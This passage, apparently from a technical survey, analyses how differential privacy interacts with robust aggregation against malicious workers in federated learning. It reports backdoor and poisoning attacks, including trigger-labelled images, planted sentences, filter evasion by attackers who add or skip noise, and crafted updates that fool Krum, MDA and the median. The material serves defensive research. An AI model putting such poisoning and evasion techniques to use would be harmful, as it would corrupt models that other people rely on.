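Results on their other datasets are similar. In an image task where the attacker labelled red cars as cats, clipping alone cut the backdoor's success from 90% to 26%. Central DP cut it to 48% with ε = 6 and to 8% with ε = 2.8, but the stronger setting also lowered accuracy from 84% to 78%. In a task that sorts tweets into positive and negative, central DP with ε = 2.2 reduced the backdoor's success from 95% to 15%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, barely better than guessing, so part of the apparent protection comes from the model having learned little. In a word-prediction task with 51,548 Reddit users, three planted sentences about London still worked 39% to 50% of the time at ε = 1.2.

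More attackers weaken the defence but don't immediately defeat it. When Naseri and colleagues made ten of 100 workers malicious on the digit task, central DP at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 67% to 20%. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee for ten workers, since its factor is 10¹³. The reduction holds for the attack they ran, but a better attack could undo it.

Newer tests with more attackers are less encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, trained a digit classifier on 30 workers per round, each adding its own noise under a record-level guarantee of ε = 5. Malicious workers added a white square to half of their images and followed the privacy protocol. The backdoor succeeded 41% of the time with two malicious workers, 82% with four and 97% with six, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 90%. This fits the theory, because a record-level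 ε gives almost no protection against a worker that has poisoned half of its data.

Adding a filter did not reliably help. DeepSight looks for updates that make a model behave unusually. With six malicious workers, it removed 96% of the malicious updates when the attackers skipped the noise, and the backdoor succeeded only 11% of the time. When the attackers added the noise, DeepSight removed nothing and the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time. FreqFed, which converts updates into frequency components and groups them, had the opposite weakness. The backdoor succeeded 12% of the time when the attackers added the noise and 100% of the time when they skipped it. The defender doesn't know in advance which kind of attacker it faces, and an attack that Li and colleagues designed for this setting succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six filters.

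### From privacy to robustness with a trusted server

For a server that sees exact records, the theory is much more favourable. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, start from a private procedure that gives a good answer on clean data except with probability β. Applying group privacy to the event "the answer is bad", they show that after k corrupted records the procedure fails with probability at most

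e^(kε)·(β + kδ).

A private procedure is therefore robust without extra design, provided that β and δ are tiny. Suppose an attacker corrupts 100 of 10,000 records and ε is 0.1, which makes e^(kε) about 22,000. If β is 10⁻⁷ and δ is 10⁻⁹, the chance of failure stays below 0.5%. With the more usual δ of 10⁻⁵, the bound on that chance is about 22, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

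For a private algorithm to withstand a fixed share of corrupted records at a fixed ε, its failure probability β must shrink exponentially as the dataset grows. Ordinary algorithms reach low failure rates by running several times and keeping the best result, but each extra run on private data uses more of the privacy budget. Georgiev and Hopkins note that the best possible private estimators often have such small failure rates. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) write in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* that most fast private estimators do not. These results concern problems such as estimating a mean, and they do not give a comparable failure probability for training a neural network.

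### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

The idea of using robust estimators to build private ones goes back to Dwork and Lei, who wrote in 2009 that robust estimators "present an excellent starting point for differentially private estimators" (quoted by Hopkins and colleagues). A robust estimator is not private by itself. A median, for example, has no randomness, so changing one record can make a previously certain result impossible. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) names two deeper differences. Privacy must hold for every dataset, while robustness makes sense only if the honest data follow some assumed distribution. Privacy also requires the result to be insensitive to ordinary records, while robustness concerns only outliers.

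Hopkins and colleagues bridge the gap with a conversion that works on any robust estimator with a known error at each level of corruption:

1. Choose a tolerance, the error one is willing to accept.
2. Give every possible answer a score, the smallest number of records one would have to change for the robust estimator to return something within the tolerance of that answer.
3. Draw the answer at random, giving each one a weight of e^(−ε × score).

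Suppose nine people report the numbers 1 to 9, and the estimator is the median, which is 5. Let the tolerance be zero and allow only whole numbers. Getting a median of 6 takes one change, such as turning the 5 into a 9. Getting 7 takes two changes, and 9 takes four. Five changes alter a majority of the reports, so they can move the median to any number. With ε = 1, the answer 5 has a weight of 1, 6 has 0.37, 7 has 0.14, 9 has 0.02, and every number outside the range has 0.007.

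The draw is private because replacing one person's record changes every score by at most 1. Each weight and the total of the weights then change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the result is 2ε-differentially private with δ = 0. In the earlier example with 101 workers, one worker's switch moved the median from −1 to +1. If the draw could return only those two values, it would return −1 with probability 73% before the switch and 27% after it, so an observer of the result would learn a little about that worker but nothing certain.

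Accuracy depends on how many wrong answers are available. If the server allows whole numbers from 1 to a million, the answers above 9 have a combined weight of about 6,700, against 2.1 for the answers from 1 to 9, so the draw almost always returns one of the wrong answers above 9. With 101 people reporting the numbers 1 to 101, a far-off answer requires changing 51 of the reports and has a weight of about 10⁻²², so even with a million such answers the draw almost never returns one. A more robust estimator requires more changes to produce a bad answer, which makes bad answers less likely and reduces the accuracy lost to privacy.

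In D dimensions the supply of wrong answers grows like a volume, as distance to the power D, so the number of records has to grow with D as well. Let α(η) be the estimator's error when a share η of the records is corrupt, and let α(η₀) be the chosen tolerance. Leaving out small terms, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the private answer is within twice the tolerance, except with probability 2β, if the number of records n satisfies

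n ≥ [D·ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β)] / (ηε) for every η from η₀ to 1.

To estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each dimension to within an error α, this method needs about d/α² + d/(αε) + d·ln(R)/ε records, ignoring constants, if the mean is known to lie within a distance R of zero. Without privacy, only the first term is needed. With d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 690, so privacy requires about 17% more data. The method also tolerates corrupted records, which add an error roughly equal to their share of the data. Unlike the error of the coordinate-wise median, this error does not grow with √d.

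The conversion depends on several conditions:

- The server must see the exact records.
- The accuracy guarantee assumes that the honest records follow the expected kind of distribution, though the privacy guarantee does not.
- The possible answers must have a known limit, like R above. A version with δ above zero removes this condition, but its estimator must be stable on every dataset or else refuse to answer.
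- Computing a score means searching over all the ways of changing the data, which in general takes exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including the mean and covariance of bell-shaped data.

Federated training of a large model provides too few records for the formula, which requires more records than there are parameters. Each update would count as one record, so Gboard's 6,500 phones per round are far too few for a model with millions of parameters. The theory shows that privacy and robustness are compatible at a trusted server, but it does not provide a ready method for training neural networks.

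### Why local noise makes a survey easier to rig

Differential privacy can make manipulation easier when people add noise to their own data. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) studies surveys in which each person sends one randomised report. It proves that if privacy is strong or the list of possible answers is long, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the participants can completely obscure how the true answers are distributed.

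A yes-or-no survey shows how this happens. Each phone sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, phones send the truth 52.5% of the time. If 30% of people would truthfully answer yes, about 49.0% of the reports are yes. As the true share rises from 0% to 100%, the expected share of yes reports rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. To recover the true share, the server has to multiply differences in the reported share by 20, which magnifies the effect of false reports as well as honest ones.

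The next table shows the server's average estimate when the true share among honest people is 30% and every attacker sends yes without randomising.

| Privacy of each report | Estimate with 2% attackers | Estimate with 5% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| ε = 4 | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| ε = 1 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| ε = 0.1 | 50.4% | 81.0% |

Recruiting more honest people doesn't help if the attackers' share stays the same. The server also cannot pick out the false reports, since about half of the honest phones send yes too. At ε = 4, the value Apple once gave for a Safari feature, a yes-or-no question is hardly easier to rig than an ordinary poll. However, Apple's text statistics have far more possible answers, and Cheu and colleagues found that the attack also works in that case.

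The harm comes from attackers skipping the noise. If the 2% of attackers lied about their answer but let the phone randomise it, the average estimate would be 31.4%, the same as with no privacy. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites a general result that local DP and robustness do not interfere when attackers can corrupt only the data that go into the randomiser. An enclave on the phone that enforces the noise would therefore remove this weakness. Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that imitate central DP. They add that existing local protocols differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, even when they are equally accurate with honest participants.

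Naseri and colleagues tested federated training in which honest workers added local noise but malicious workers skipped it. The backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from about 96% to 76% in the digit task with 30 malicious workers out of 100.

### When one defence will do

DP alone can be enough if a trusted server or an enclave clips the updates and adds the noise, the guarantee covers whole workers, and an attacker can control only a few of them. A designer can check the last condition before training. If a harmful outcome has probability p on clean data and δ is negligible, group privacy stops an attacker from making it certain as long as the number of malicious workers, k, is below ln(1/p)/ε. For a one-in-a-million outcome, this allows 13 malicious workers at ε = 1 and 138 at ε = 0.1. These limits may suit a service with millions of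 verified users, but not one where an attacker can register thousands of fake accounts. With that many attackers, the operator can rely only on how well clipping has worked against the attacks people have tried.

If nobody needs to hide the data from the server or from users of the model, clipping or a robust rule is enough, and adding as much noise as DP requires mostly lowers accuracy for little benefit. In the experiment above, clipping stopped one exaggerating attacker among 24. Defending against a larger group requires a rule that tolerates a stated number of attackers. Neither clipping nor a robust rule hides any record, even one with little influence on the result.

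When a trusted server computes a modest number of statistics, such as the averages of a hundred measurements over many thousands of patients, a single randomised procedure can provide both privacy and robustness with slightly more data. One defence is not enough when the server is untrusted and workers may send anything. Requiring each worker to add noise does not stop a malicious worker from skipping it, and a robust aggregation rule does not stop the server from reading the updates. Allouah and colleagues prove that privacy and robustness conflict in this setting, so a designer who needs both has to accept an extra loss of accuracy.

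## Estimating the accuracy cost before training

Designers who need both defences and don't trust the server know the number of workers, the share that may be malicious, the records each worker holds, the size of the model and the privacy budget before training starts. In 2021 Guerraoui and colleagues used these numbers to derive a limit on the share of malicious workers, and the limit is so strict that it practically excludes large models. A 2023 formula from an overlapping team, also at EPFL, is much less restrictive. Both are useful for planning, but neither gives the accuracy a designer will get.

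### Comparing the spread of updates with the true gradient

Guerraoui and colleagues use a definition of robustness from Blanchard and colleagues. In every round, the combined update must on average point within a fixed angle, smaller than 90 degrees, of the true gradient, which is the gradient over all the data. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on what the malicious workers send. Researchers therefore check a condition that involves only the honest updates:

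(spread of the honest updates) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k.

The spread is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The value of k depends on the aggregation rule, the number of workers n and the number of malicious workers f. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, has k = (n − f)/(√8·f). With 10 malicious workers out of 100, k is about 3.2, so the spread may be about three times the length of the true gradient. With 40 malicious workers, k falls to 0.53.

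Privacy noise increases the spread. If each worker adds noise of standard deviation s to each of d coordinates, the noise has a typical length of s√d. It is independent of the error v that comes from sampling a batch, so the squares add up and the condition becomes

√(v² + d·s²) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k.

With the Gaussian mechanism's formula for s, the new term d·s² equals 8dC²·ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²b²), where C is the clipping length. This term grows in proportion to d, while the gradient's length is still limited to C.

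The most favourable case has no sampling error and a true gradient of the full length C. C then cancels out, and for MDA the condition can hold only if

f/n ≤ cb/(8√d + cb), with c = ε/√ln(1.25/δ).

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, c is about 0.133. The table gives the resulting limits and those from the corresponding formula for the trimmed mean, c²b²/(16d + 2c²b²).

| Parameters (d) | Batch (b) | Largest malicious share, MDA | Largest malicious share, trimmed mean |
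|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50 | 9% | 4% |
| 69 | 500 | 50% | 44% |
| 79,510 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 25.6 million | 128 | 0.04% | 0.00007% |

The model with 69 parameters is a simple classifier of phishing websites, and the largest is ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50 system could tolerate 0.04% malicious workers, or about one in 2,400. Tolerating 10% would require a batch of about 34,000 records per worker. Guerraoui and colleagues give a lower figure, over 5,000, because they drop the constants and compare the batch size b with √d. They call even that impractical.

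The coordinate-wise median does even worse. Its k shrinks as the number of workers grows, so the batch size must grow with √(nd), no matter how few workers are malicious. With 100 workers and the same privacy budget, the median needs a batch size of at least 1,250 for the 69-parameter model and about 760,000 for ResNet-50.

Even these limits are optimistic, because gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum while the noise stays the same size. When the true gradient is a tenth of the clipping length, the limit for 69 parameters and a batch of 500 drops from 50% to 9%. The privacy budget of ε = 0.5 also covers only one round. Keeping ε = 0.5 for the whole run requires a much smaller budget per round, although drawing small random batches from a large dataset makes up part of the difference.

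### What a failed condition means

The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. If it holds, the rule provably resists every attack, but training may still work when it fails. Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the condition because the literature had no other way to test whether a rule meets Blanchard's definition. The 9% in the table is therefore the largest share at which the known proof could apply, and the theorem does not imply that training breaks at 10%.

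In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed that with any noise at all, no rule can satisfy the original condition everywhere, because near a minimum the true gradient approaches zero while the noise does not shrink. Since every private system fails the condition, it can't help a designer choose between them.

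Their repair is to require the condition only where the true gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then provably reaches a point where the gradient is about as short as η, and the remaining error depends on how large η has to be. For MDA, their formula gives a minimum of

η² ≥ 32·(f/(n − f))²·C²·d·ln(1.25b/(mδ)) / (bm(e^ε − 1)),

where m is the size of the dataset that all workers draw from. Take 15 workers, 3 of them malicious, a network with 79,510 parameters, 60,000 images, clipping at 2, and a budget per round of ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001. A batch of 1,000 requires η to be at least 0.6, so the guarantee can only bring the gradient down to 30% of its maximum length. A batch of 50 requires at least 2.1. Clipping at 2 means that no gradient is ever that long, and the guarantee is empty.

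Yet Guerraoui and colleagues saw reasonable accuracy in experiments that violated even the relaxed condition. They suggest that the condition is too strict and that the attacks researchers know how to carry out are weaker than the worst case. A designer can't tell from the experiments how much each explanation contributes. If weak attacks are the main reason, the accuracy may not hold up against a better attack. The paper now opens with a note that calls its model of robustness restrictive and refers readers to the 2023 analysis.

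The first 2021 paper also contains an estimate that doesn't depend on the condition. It assumes that some rule, known or unknown, meets Blanchard's definition despite the noise. For well-behaved loss functions, the training error after T rounds is then of order d·ln(1/δ)/(Tb²ε²), with ε again covering one round. Without privacy noise, the error also falls as 1/T but doesn't grow with d. To show that the factor d can occur, the paper uses a hypothetical rule that returns one honest worker's update each round. This rule is robust, but it doesn't reduce the noise by averaging across workers, so the number of workers doesn't appear in the formula. Later analyses improve on this point.

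### The three terms of the 2023 formula

In their trilemma paper, Allouah and colleagues drop the angle requirement and ask how far the final model's training loss lies above the lowest achievable loss on the honest workers' data. Their answer has the order

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G².

Here ε covers the entire training run, m is the number of records each worker holds, and the guarantee protects each individual record from everyone, including the server. G measures heterogeneity as the typical distance between one honest worker's gradient, computed on all its data, and the average of the honest workers' gradients.

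The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error due to privacy alone. To stay within a total privacy budget over T rounds, each worker must add noise with variance proportional to T/(ε²m²) to each coordinate. Averaging over n workers and T rounds divides this variance by nT, and summing over d coordinates multiplies it by d. The number of rounds cancels, and so does the batch size if it is not too small.

The term (f/n)·G² is the error due to robustness alone. No amount of data or computing removes it, because malicious workers can pass for honest ones with unusual data. The middle term, (f/n)/(ε²m²), is the error due to the interaction between the two defences, and it appears only when the system uses both.

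Doubling ε or the number of records per worker cuts the two terms that involve noise to a quarter. Doubling the number of workers while keeping the same fraction of them malicious halves the privacy term and leaves the other two unchanged. The heterogeneity term shrinks only if the workers' data is more similar or fewer workers are malicious.

The paper proves the formula's upper and lower bounds under different assumptions. The lower bound is meant to apply to every possible method. It assumes local noise, the squared loss (the squared distance between the model and each data point) and a G of at least 1. It also assumes a very small privacy budget, ε ≤ 1/(4√(2n·ln(m+1))), which is 0.0067 for 100 workers with 1,000 records each. According to the paper, the limit on ε could be dropped in exchange for a slightly weaker result.

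The upper bound comes from a method that achieves the formula up to a factor of ln(1/δ). Workers add noise to their gradients and send running averages of them to the server, which combines these with SMEA. This rule picks the n − f updates whose largest spread in any direction is smallest, and averages them. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point and at least a minimum curvature everywhere. It also assumes that no gradient exceeds a fixed length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* objects that this assumption fails even for simple quadratic functions. The squared loss in the lower bound is quadratic, so the two bounds do not strictly cover the same problems.

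### The argument for the interaction term

The proof of the middle term looks at one honest worker whose data the server has to learn about through private messages. With n = 100 and f = 10 it goes as follows:

1. The first worker holds any list of m values, each +1 or −1. Of the others, 89 hold only +1 and 10 hold only −1.
2. The server cannot know who is honest. The ten workers with −1 may be the malicious ones. Alternatively, ten of the workers with +1 are malicious, and those with −1 are honest. The first worker is honest in both cases.
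3. A robust method must do well in both cases, so its output cannot be far from either honest average. From this the authors derive a limit on the distance between the output and the first worker's own average.
4. Everything the server knows about the first worker came through messages that satisfy (ε, δ)-DP. A 2016 theorem by Steinke and Ullman implies that any estimate of the worker's average made this way has a squared error of at least about ln(1/δ)/(ε²m²).
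5. Combining the two limits gives an error of at least (f + 1)/(n − f) times that amount, which is roughly the middle term.

The inequality in step 3 of the proof limits the squared distance to (n − f)/(f + 1) times the method's error, plus 4. Two numbers between −1 and 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the 4 alone allows any output in that range, even one that ignores the first worker completely. Ignoring that worker would also add very little error, because one worker among 90 can move the honest average by at most 0.022.

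The proof absorbs the 4 using the fact that robustness alone forces an error of order f/n when G is at least 1. The whole lower bound then comes from the heterogeneity term, so the proof doesn't establish whether every method must incur the middle term. But later work, such as *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, describes the middle term as unavoidable.

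There is better evidence that the interaction between robust aggregation and privacy noise causes some loss of accuracy. Cheu and colleagues proved that local noise makes surveys easier to manipulate, and in the example with a hundred workers, the push on the median grew in proportion to the noise. The middle term is best read as part of what a known method guarantees, and the true minimum could be lower.

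### Worked costs for a million parameters

The privacy and interaction noise terms both contain the factor 1/(ε²m²), so their ratio doesn't depend on the privacy budget or the amount of data. With 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, and a model with a million parameters, the privacy term is d/n = 10,000 times this factor and the interaction term is f/n = 0.1 times it. The interaction term is thus 0.00001 of the privacy term, or f/d in general. In their conference slides, Allouah and colleagues point out that the privacy term alone dominates the interaction term once the model has at least as many parameters as there are malicious workers.

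That holds only for rules as good as SMEA, whose error depends on the variance in the single direction with the largest spread. Privacy noise has the same variance in every direction, so its total variance is d times the variance in any one direction. The known guarantees for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and similar rules depend on the total variance, which multiplies the interaction term by d. That term becomes fd/n = 100,000, or 10 times the privacy term. With these rules, this ratio equals f, the number of malicious workers.

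The figure of 0.00001 is too low for SMEA. With only 90 honest updates in a million dimensions, some directions receive far more than an even share of the noise by chance. The full theorem therefore multiplies the interaction term by 1 + d/(n − f), which is about 11,000 here. The short formula omits this factor because the extra amount it adds is at most of the same order of magnitude as the privacy term.

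| Term | Formula, in units of 1/(ε²m²) | Value | Relative to the privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | d/n | 10,000 | 1 |
| Interaction, SMEA, short formula | f/n | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Interaction, SMEA, full theorem | (f/n)(1 + d/(n − f)) | 1,111 | 0.11 |
| Interaction, rules with an extra factor d | fd/n | 100,000 | 10 |

Realistically, the best rule probably adds about a tenth to the accuracy loss from privacy, and the other rules may multiply that loss. The tenfold figure is a worst case, because the guarantee allows honest updates to have any distribution with a given spread. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise, and the shift that malicious updates cause in the median is known for that distribution. When 10% of updates are malicious, the shift is 0.14 standard deviations per coordinate, which gives a squared error of about twice the privacy term.

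The amount of data per worker matters as much as the aggregation rule. The next table compares two federations that each have a million records in total, again with a million parameters, 10% malicious workers and ε = 1 for each record. Gradients have length at most 1, and G is 0.3.

| Term, ignoring constants and logarithms | 100 hospitals, 10,000 records each | 10,000 practices, 100 records each |
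|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Interaction, SMEA, full theorem | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Interaction, rules with an extra factor d | 0.001 | 10 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.009 | 0.009 |

For the hospitals, heterogeneity reduces accuracy the most under every rule, so loosening ε helps little. For the small practices, the choice of rule determines whether the guarantee is useful, since a model with a loss of 10 is not. Recruiting more practices doesn't help, because the interaction term depends only on the malicious share and the records per worker. SMEA would fix the problem in theory, but it takes too long to compute with 10,000 workers.

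### The estimate with a trusted server

If the server adds the noise, the interaction term is smaller. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, from November 2026, analyses a trusted server that hides each worker's entire contribution. The server combines the updates with a trimmed mean and then adds noise once. For strongly convex losses, the privacy term is d/(ε²n²), and the interaction term is f/n times that. These terms no longer depend on m, the number of records per worker, because in the worst case all m records are copies of the same record and reveal no more than a single copy.

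The paper compares this with CAFCOR, the shared-seed method that needs no trusted server. When d exceeds n, CAFCOR's interaction term is about f times the privacy term. With 10 malicious workers out of 100, trusting the server reduces the interaction term from about 10 times the privacy term to a tenth of it. The privacy term is the larger obstacle at this level of protection. With a million parameters and ε = 1, it is 100 for 100 workers and falls to 0.01 only at 10,000.

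The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, in which the privacy term carries a factor of 1 + f/n. This factor is between 1 and 1.5 because fewer than half the workers are malicious, so it can be absorbed into the bound's unspecified constants. The method's noise formula is more informative for a designer. With 10 malicious workers out of 100, the server needs 62% more noise variance for the trimmed mean than for the plain average.

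### Constants, deep networks and test accuracy

All these formulas give orders of magnitude, and the constants they omit are large. For the heterogeneity term, with 100 workers of which 10 are malicious, the proof of the lower bound gives an error of at least 0.0078·G². The theorem behind the upper bound guarantees an error of at most 270·G² for a loss with the same curvature, about 35,000 times as much. SMEA's interaction term is a tenth of the privacy term in the table above, but 81 times the privacy term with the theorem's printed constants. These numbers are by-products of the proofs and a poor guide to what happens in practice, but they do show that the formulas should not be used to predict the loss of a particular system.

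Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which the theory gives a weaker guarantee. Allouah and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the gradient at a model that the method picks at random from all the rounds, not at the last model. A short gradient means only that the loss is flat around the chosen model, which may still be a poor one. The noise terms are also under a square root in this bound, so doubling ε or the records per worker halves them instead of cutting them to a quarter.

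*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* reaches a similar result without assuming bounded gradients. Its interaction term is √(f/n) times the privacy term, or about a third of it when 10% of workers are malicious. The full 2023 theorem gives the same ratio after taking the square root, so this is the best-supported estimate for neural networks with a good aggregation rule. The estimate leaves out the constants.

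The formulas also concern loss on the training data, which can change a lot without affecting accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and noise lowers this to 0.6. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer is still correct. With only two classes, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 but makes the answer wrong. Accuracy on new data also differs from accuracy on the training data, and noise can widen or narrow that gap.

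The formulas are most reliable for predicting how the accuracy loss scales. Suppose a pilot run at ε = 4 shows that noise raises the training loss by 0.05. At ε = 2, the formulas suggest an increase between 0.1 (if the loss behaves as in the non-convex bound) and 0.2 (if it behaves as in the strongly convex one). The pilot run provides the constant missing from the theory, as long as it uses the same aggregation rule, model size and share of malicious participants as the final system.

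## Choosing an aggregation rule that works on noisy updates

A pilot run has to use the same aggregation rule as the final system because rules react very differently to noise. The best rule and the median have very different interaction terms because they identify unusual updates in different ways. Noise hides malicious updates from rules that compare whole updates or single coordinates, but much less from rules that search for the direction in which the updates spread most.

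### Why distance and single coordinates mislead

Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the update with the lowest score. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the set of n − f updates with the smallest maximum pairwise distance. Both rules assume that honest updates lie closer to each other than malicious ones do.

In the running example, a model has a million parameters, each worker adds noise of 0.19 per coordinate, and gradients have length at most 1. An honest update is then about 194 from the average of the honest updates, and two honest updates are about 274 apart. These distances come almost entirely from the noise, and they vary little from pair to pair because the random variations in a million independent terms average out.

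Malicious workers who can estimate the honest average can add to it a vector of length 194, the same length as the honest noise, in any harmful direction. Honest noise is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so their update lies about √(194² + 194²), or 274, from each honest one, which is also the distance between honest updates. If ten attackers among 100 workers all send this vector, their updates are identical, so Krum will probably select one of them. MDA keeps all ten, which moves the average by 10/90 of 194, or about 22, while the gradient the server wants to estimate has length at most 1.

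The median fails in a different way. The small shifts computed earlier add up to a length of 27, but no single coordinate looks suspicious because the honest values in it scatter by 0.19.

Both attacks are easy to detect along the right direction, because the total variance of the noise grows with d while its standard deviation along any fixed direction stays at 0.19. The attackers against MDA are 194 from the honest average along the harmful direction, or about 1,000 standard deviations. Those who shift the median must be at least 27 away along the direction of the shift, or about 140 standard deviations.

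The server does not know which direction is harmful, so it has to search for it. Among 90 honest updates, the direction with the widest spread has a standard deviation of about 21 by chance alone, so attacks that produce less spread than that can go undetected. Adding workers reduces the problem because it narrows the spread that arises by chance.

### The robustness coefficient

In their trilemma paper, Allouah and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Take any set S of n − f updates and compute its average and its covariance matrix, a d × d table of how the updates vary around that average. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ_max(S), is the variance along the widest direction. An aggregation rule with output R has robustness coefficient κ if

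‖R − average of S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(S)

for every such set S. The condition covers every set because the server cannot tell which n − f workers are honest. A smaller κ means that malicious workers can move the result less.

Older definitions put either the total variance or the largest squared distance between two honest updates on the right-hand side. Under the new definition, the known coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum can be up to d times larger, which explains the extra factor of d in the earlier estimates of accuracy loss.

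With few workers, the penalty is smaller than d. A set of 90 updates varies in at most 89 directions, so the total variance is at most 89 times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, however many parameters the model has. In the running example, the ratio is about 88.

### SMEA: trying every subset

Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) applies the definition directly:

1. The server lists every subset of n − f updates.
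2. For each subset, it computes the covariance matrix and its largest eigenvalue.
3. It keeps the subset with the smallest of these eigenvalues.
4. It averages the updates in that subset.

The honest updates form one of the subsets on the list, so the winning subset is never wider in its widest direction than the honest one. It also contains at least n − 2f honest updates. Malicious updates in the winning subset therefore cannot lie far from the honest ones, since they would stretch the subset along the direction in which they stand out. This argument needs no assumption about how honest updates are distributed. It gives

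κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²,

which is 0.56 for 10 malicious workers out of 100. The guarantee weakens quickly as the malicious share approaches half. For 3 malicious workers out of 7, κ is 48.

SMEA is impractical for larger groups because of the number of subsets. There are 35 subsets for 3 malicious workers out of 7, and 3,003 for 5 out of 15. For 10 out of 100 there are about 17 trillion, so a server that checked a million subsets per second would need 200 days for one round.

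Allouah and colleagues tested SMEA on the phishing website data with seven workers, three of them malicious. They trained a logistic regression with 69 parameters for 400 rounds, with batches of 25. The malicious workers trained on flipped labels, sent reversed gradients, or used one of two published attacks that start from the honest workers' average. "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) shifts that average by a multiple of the standard deviation in each coordinate, so the result stays inside the normal spread. "Fall of Empires" (FOE) subtracts a multiple of the average from itself.

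| Noise per coordinate | ε for the whole run (δ = 0.0001) | Approximate test accuracy with SMEA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.14 | 80% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.24 | 0.19 | 75% (a bit lower under FOE) |

Tolerating 43% malicious workers at such small values of ε is a good result, but SMEA is only part of the reason for it. Each worker sent a running average of its noisy gradients, with a weight of 0.99 on the past. Once this average settles, it carries only about 7% of the noise in a single gradient, so SMEA sorted updates that were far less noisy than the table suggests. The guarantee doesn't explain the result either, because a κ of 48 permits large errors. The attacks were probably weaker than the worst case.

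The only other robust rule in the experiment was Filter, an older method that runs in polynomial time, and it did about as well as SMEA. The experiment did not include a median, so it does not show that either rule beats one on this task. The model also had only 69 parameters, and checking directions helps less at that size than in a large network.

### CAF: lowering the weight of outlying updates

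Filter's theory requires the server to know an upper bound on how much honest updates vary in any direction. The server rarely has such a bound, and in the phishing experiment Allouah and colleagues simply set it to zero. Their 2025 paper replaces Filter with the covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF), which needs only an upper limit f on the number of malicious workers. CAF is the aggregation rule inside CAFCOR, the method with cancelling noise, but a server can also use it with ordinary local noise. It works as follows:

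1. Every update starts with a weight of 1.
2. The server computes the weighted average, the weighted covariance matrix and the direction in which the updates spread most.
3. If the spread in that direction is no larger than in any earlier pass, the server stores the current average as its best guess.
4. Each update gets a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The server multiplies the update's weight by 1 minus its score divided by the highest score.
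5. The server repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, and then returns the stored guess.

In a one-dimensional example with five workers, the four honest ones send 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the malicious one sends 10. The plain average is 2, so the scores, which are squared distances from it, are 4, 1, 9, 4 and 64. The malicious update's weight drops to 0, while the honest ones keep weights between 0.86 and 0.98. The new weighted average is 0.03, and the spread is much smaller, so the server stores this value. After the next pass, the weights add up to about 2, which is below n − 2f = 3, so the server returns the stored 0.03, close to the true honest average of 0.

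At least one update loses all its weight in every pass, so the procedure ends after at most 2f passes. Allouah and colleagues prove a coefficient of κ = 6f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))², which is 1.5 times SMEA's. A straightforward version takes time proportional to f(nd² + d³), which is too slow for a million parameters. The version in their experiments approximates the direction of greatest variance by repeated multiplication, without writing out the covariance matrix, and its running time grows as f·n·d·log d.

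The next table applies these coefficients to the running example with 10% malicious workers, assuming honest updates differ only in their noise. The entries are lengths and can be compared with the gradient's length, which is at most 1. The figures for MDA and the median come from the attacks described above, while those for SMEA and CAF are upper bounds that hold for any attack.

| Error in one round | 100 workers | 10,000 workers |
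|---|---|---|
| Noise left in the average of honest updates | 20 | 2.0 |
| Attack on the median | 27 | 27 |
| Attack on MDA | 22 | 22 |
| Any attack on SMEA, at most | 15 | 1.7 |
| Any attack on CAF, at most | 19 | 2.1 |

With 100 workers, the choice of rule matters less than the theory's factor of d suggests, because the ordinary noise is about as large as the damage from the attacks. With 10,000 workers, the noise in the average and the limits for SMEA and CAF fall to a tenth, while the damage to the median and MDA stays the same.

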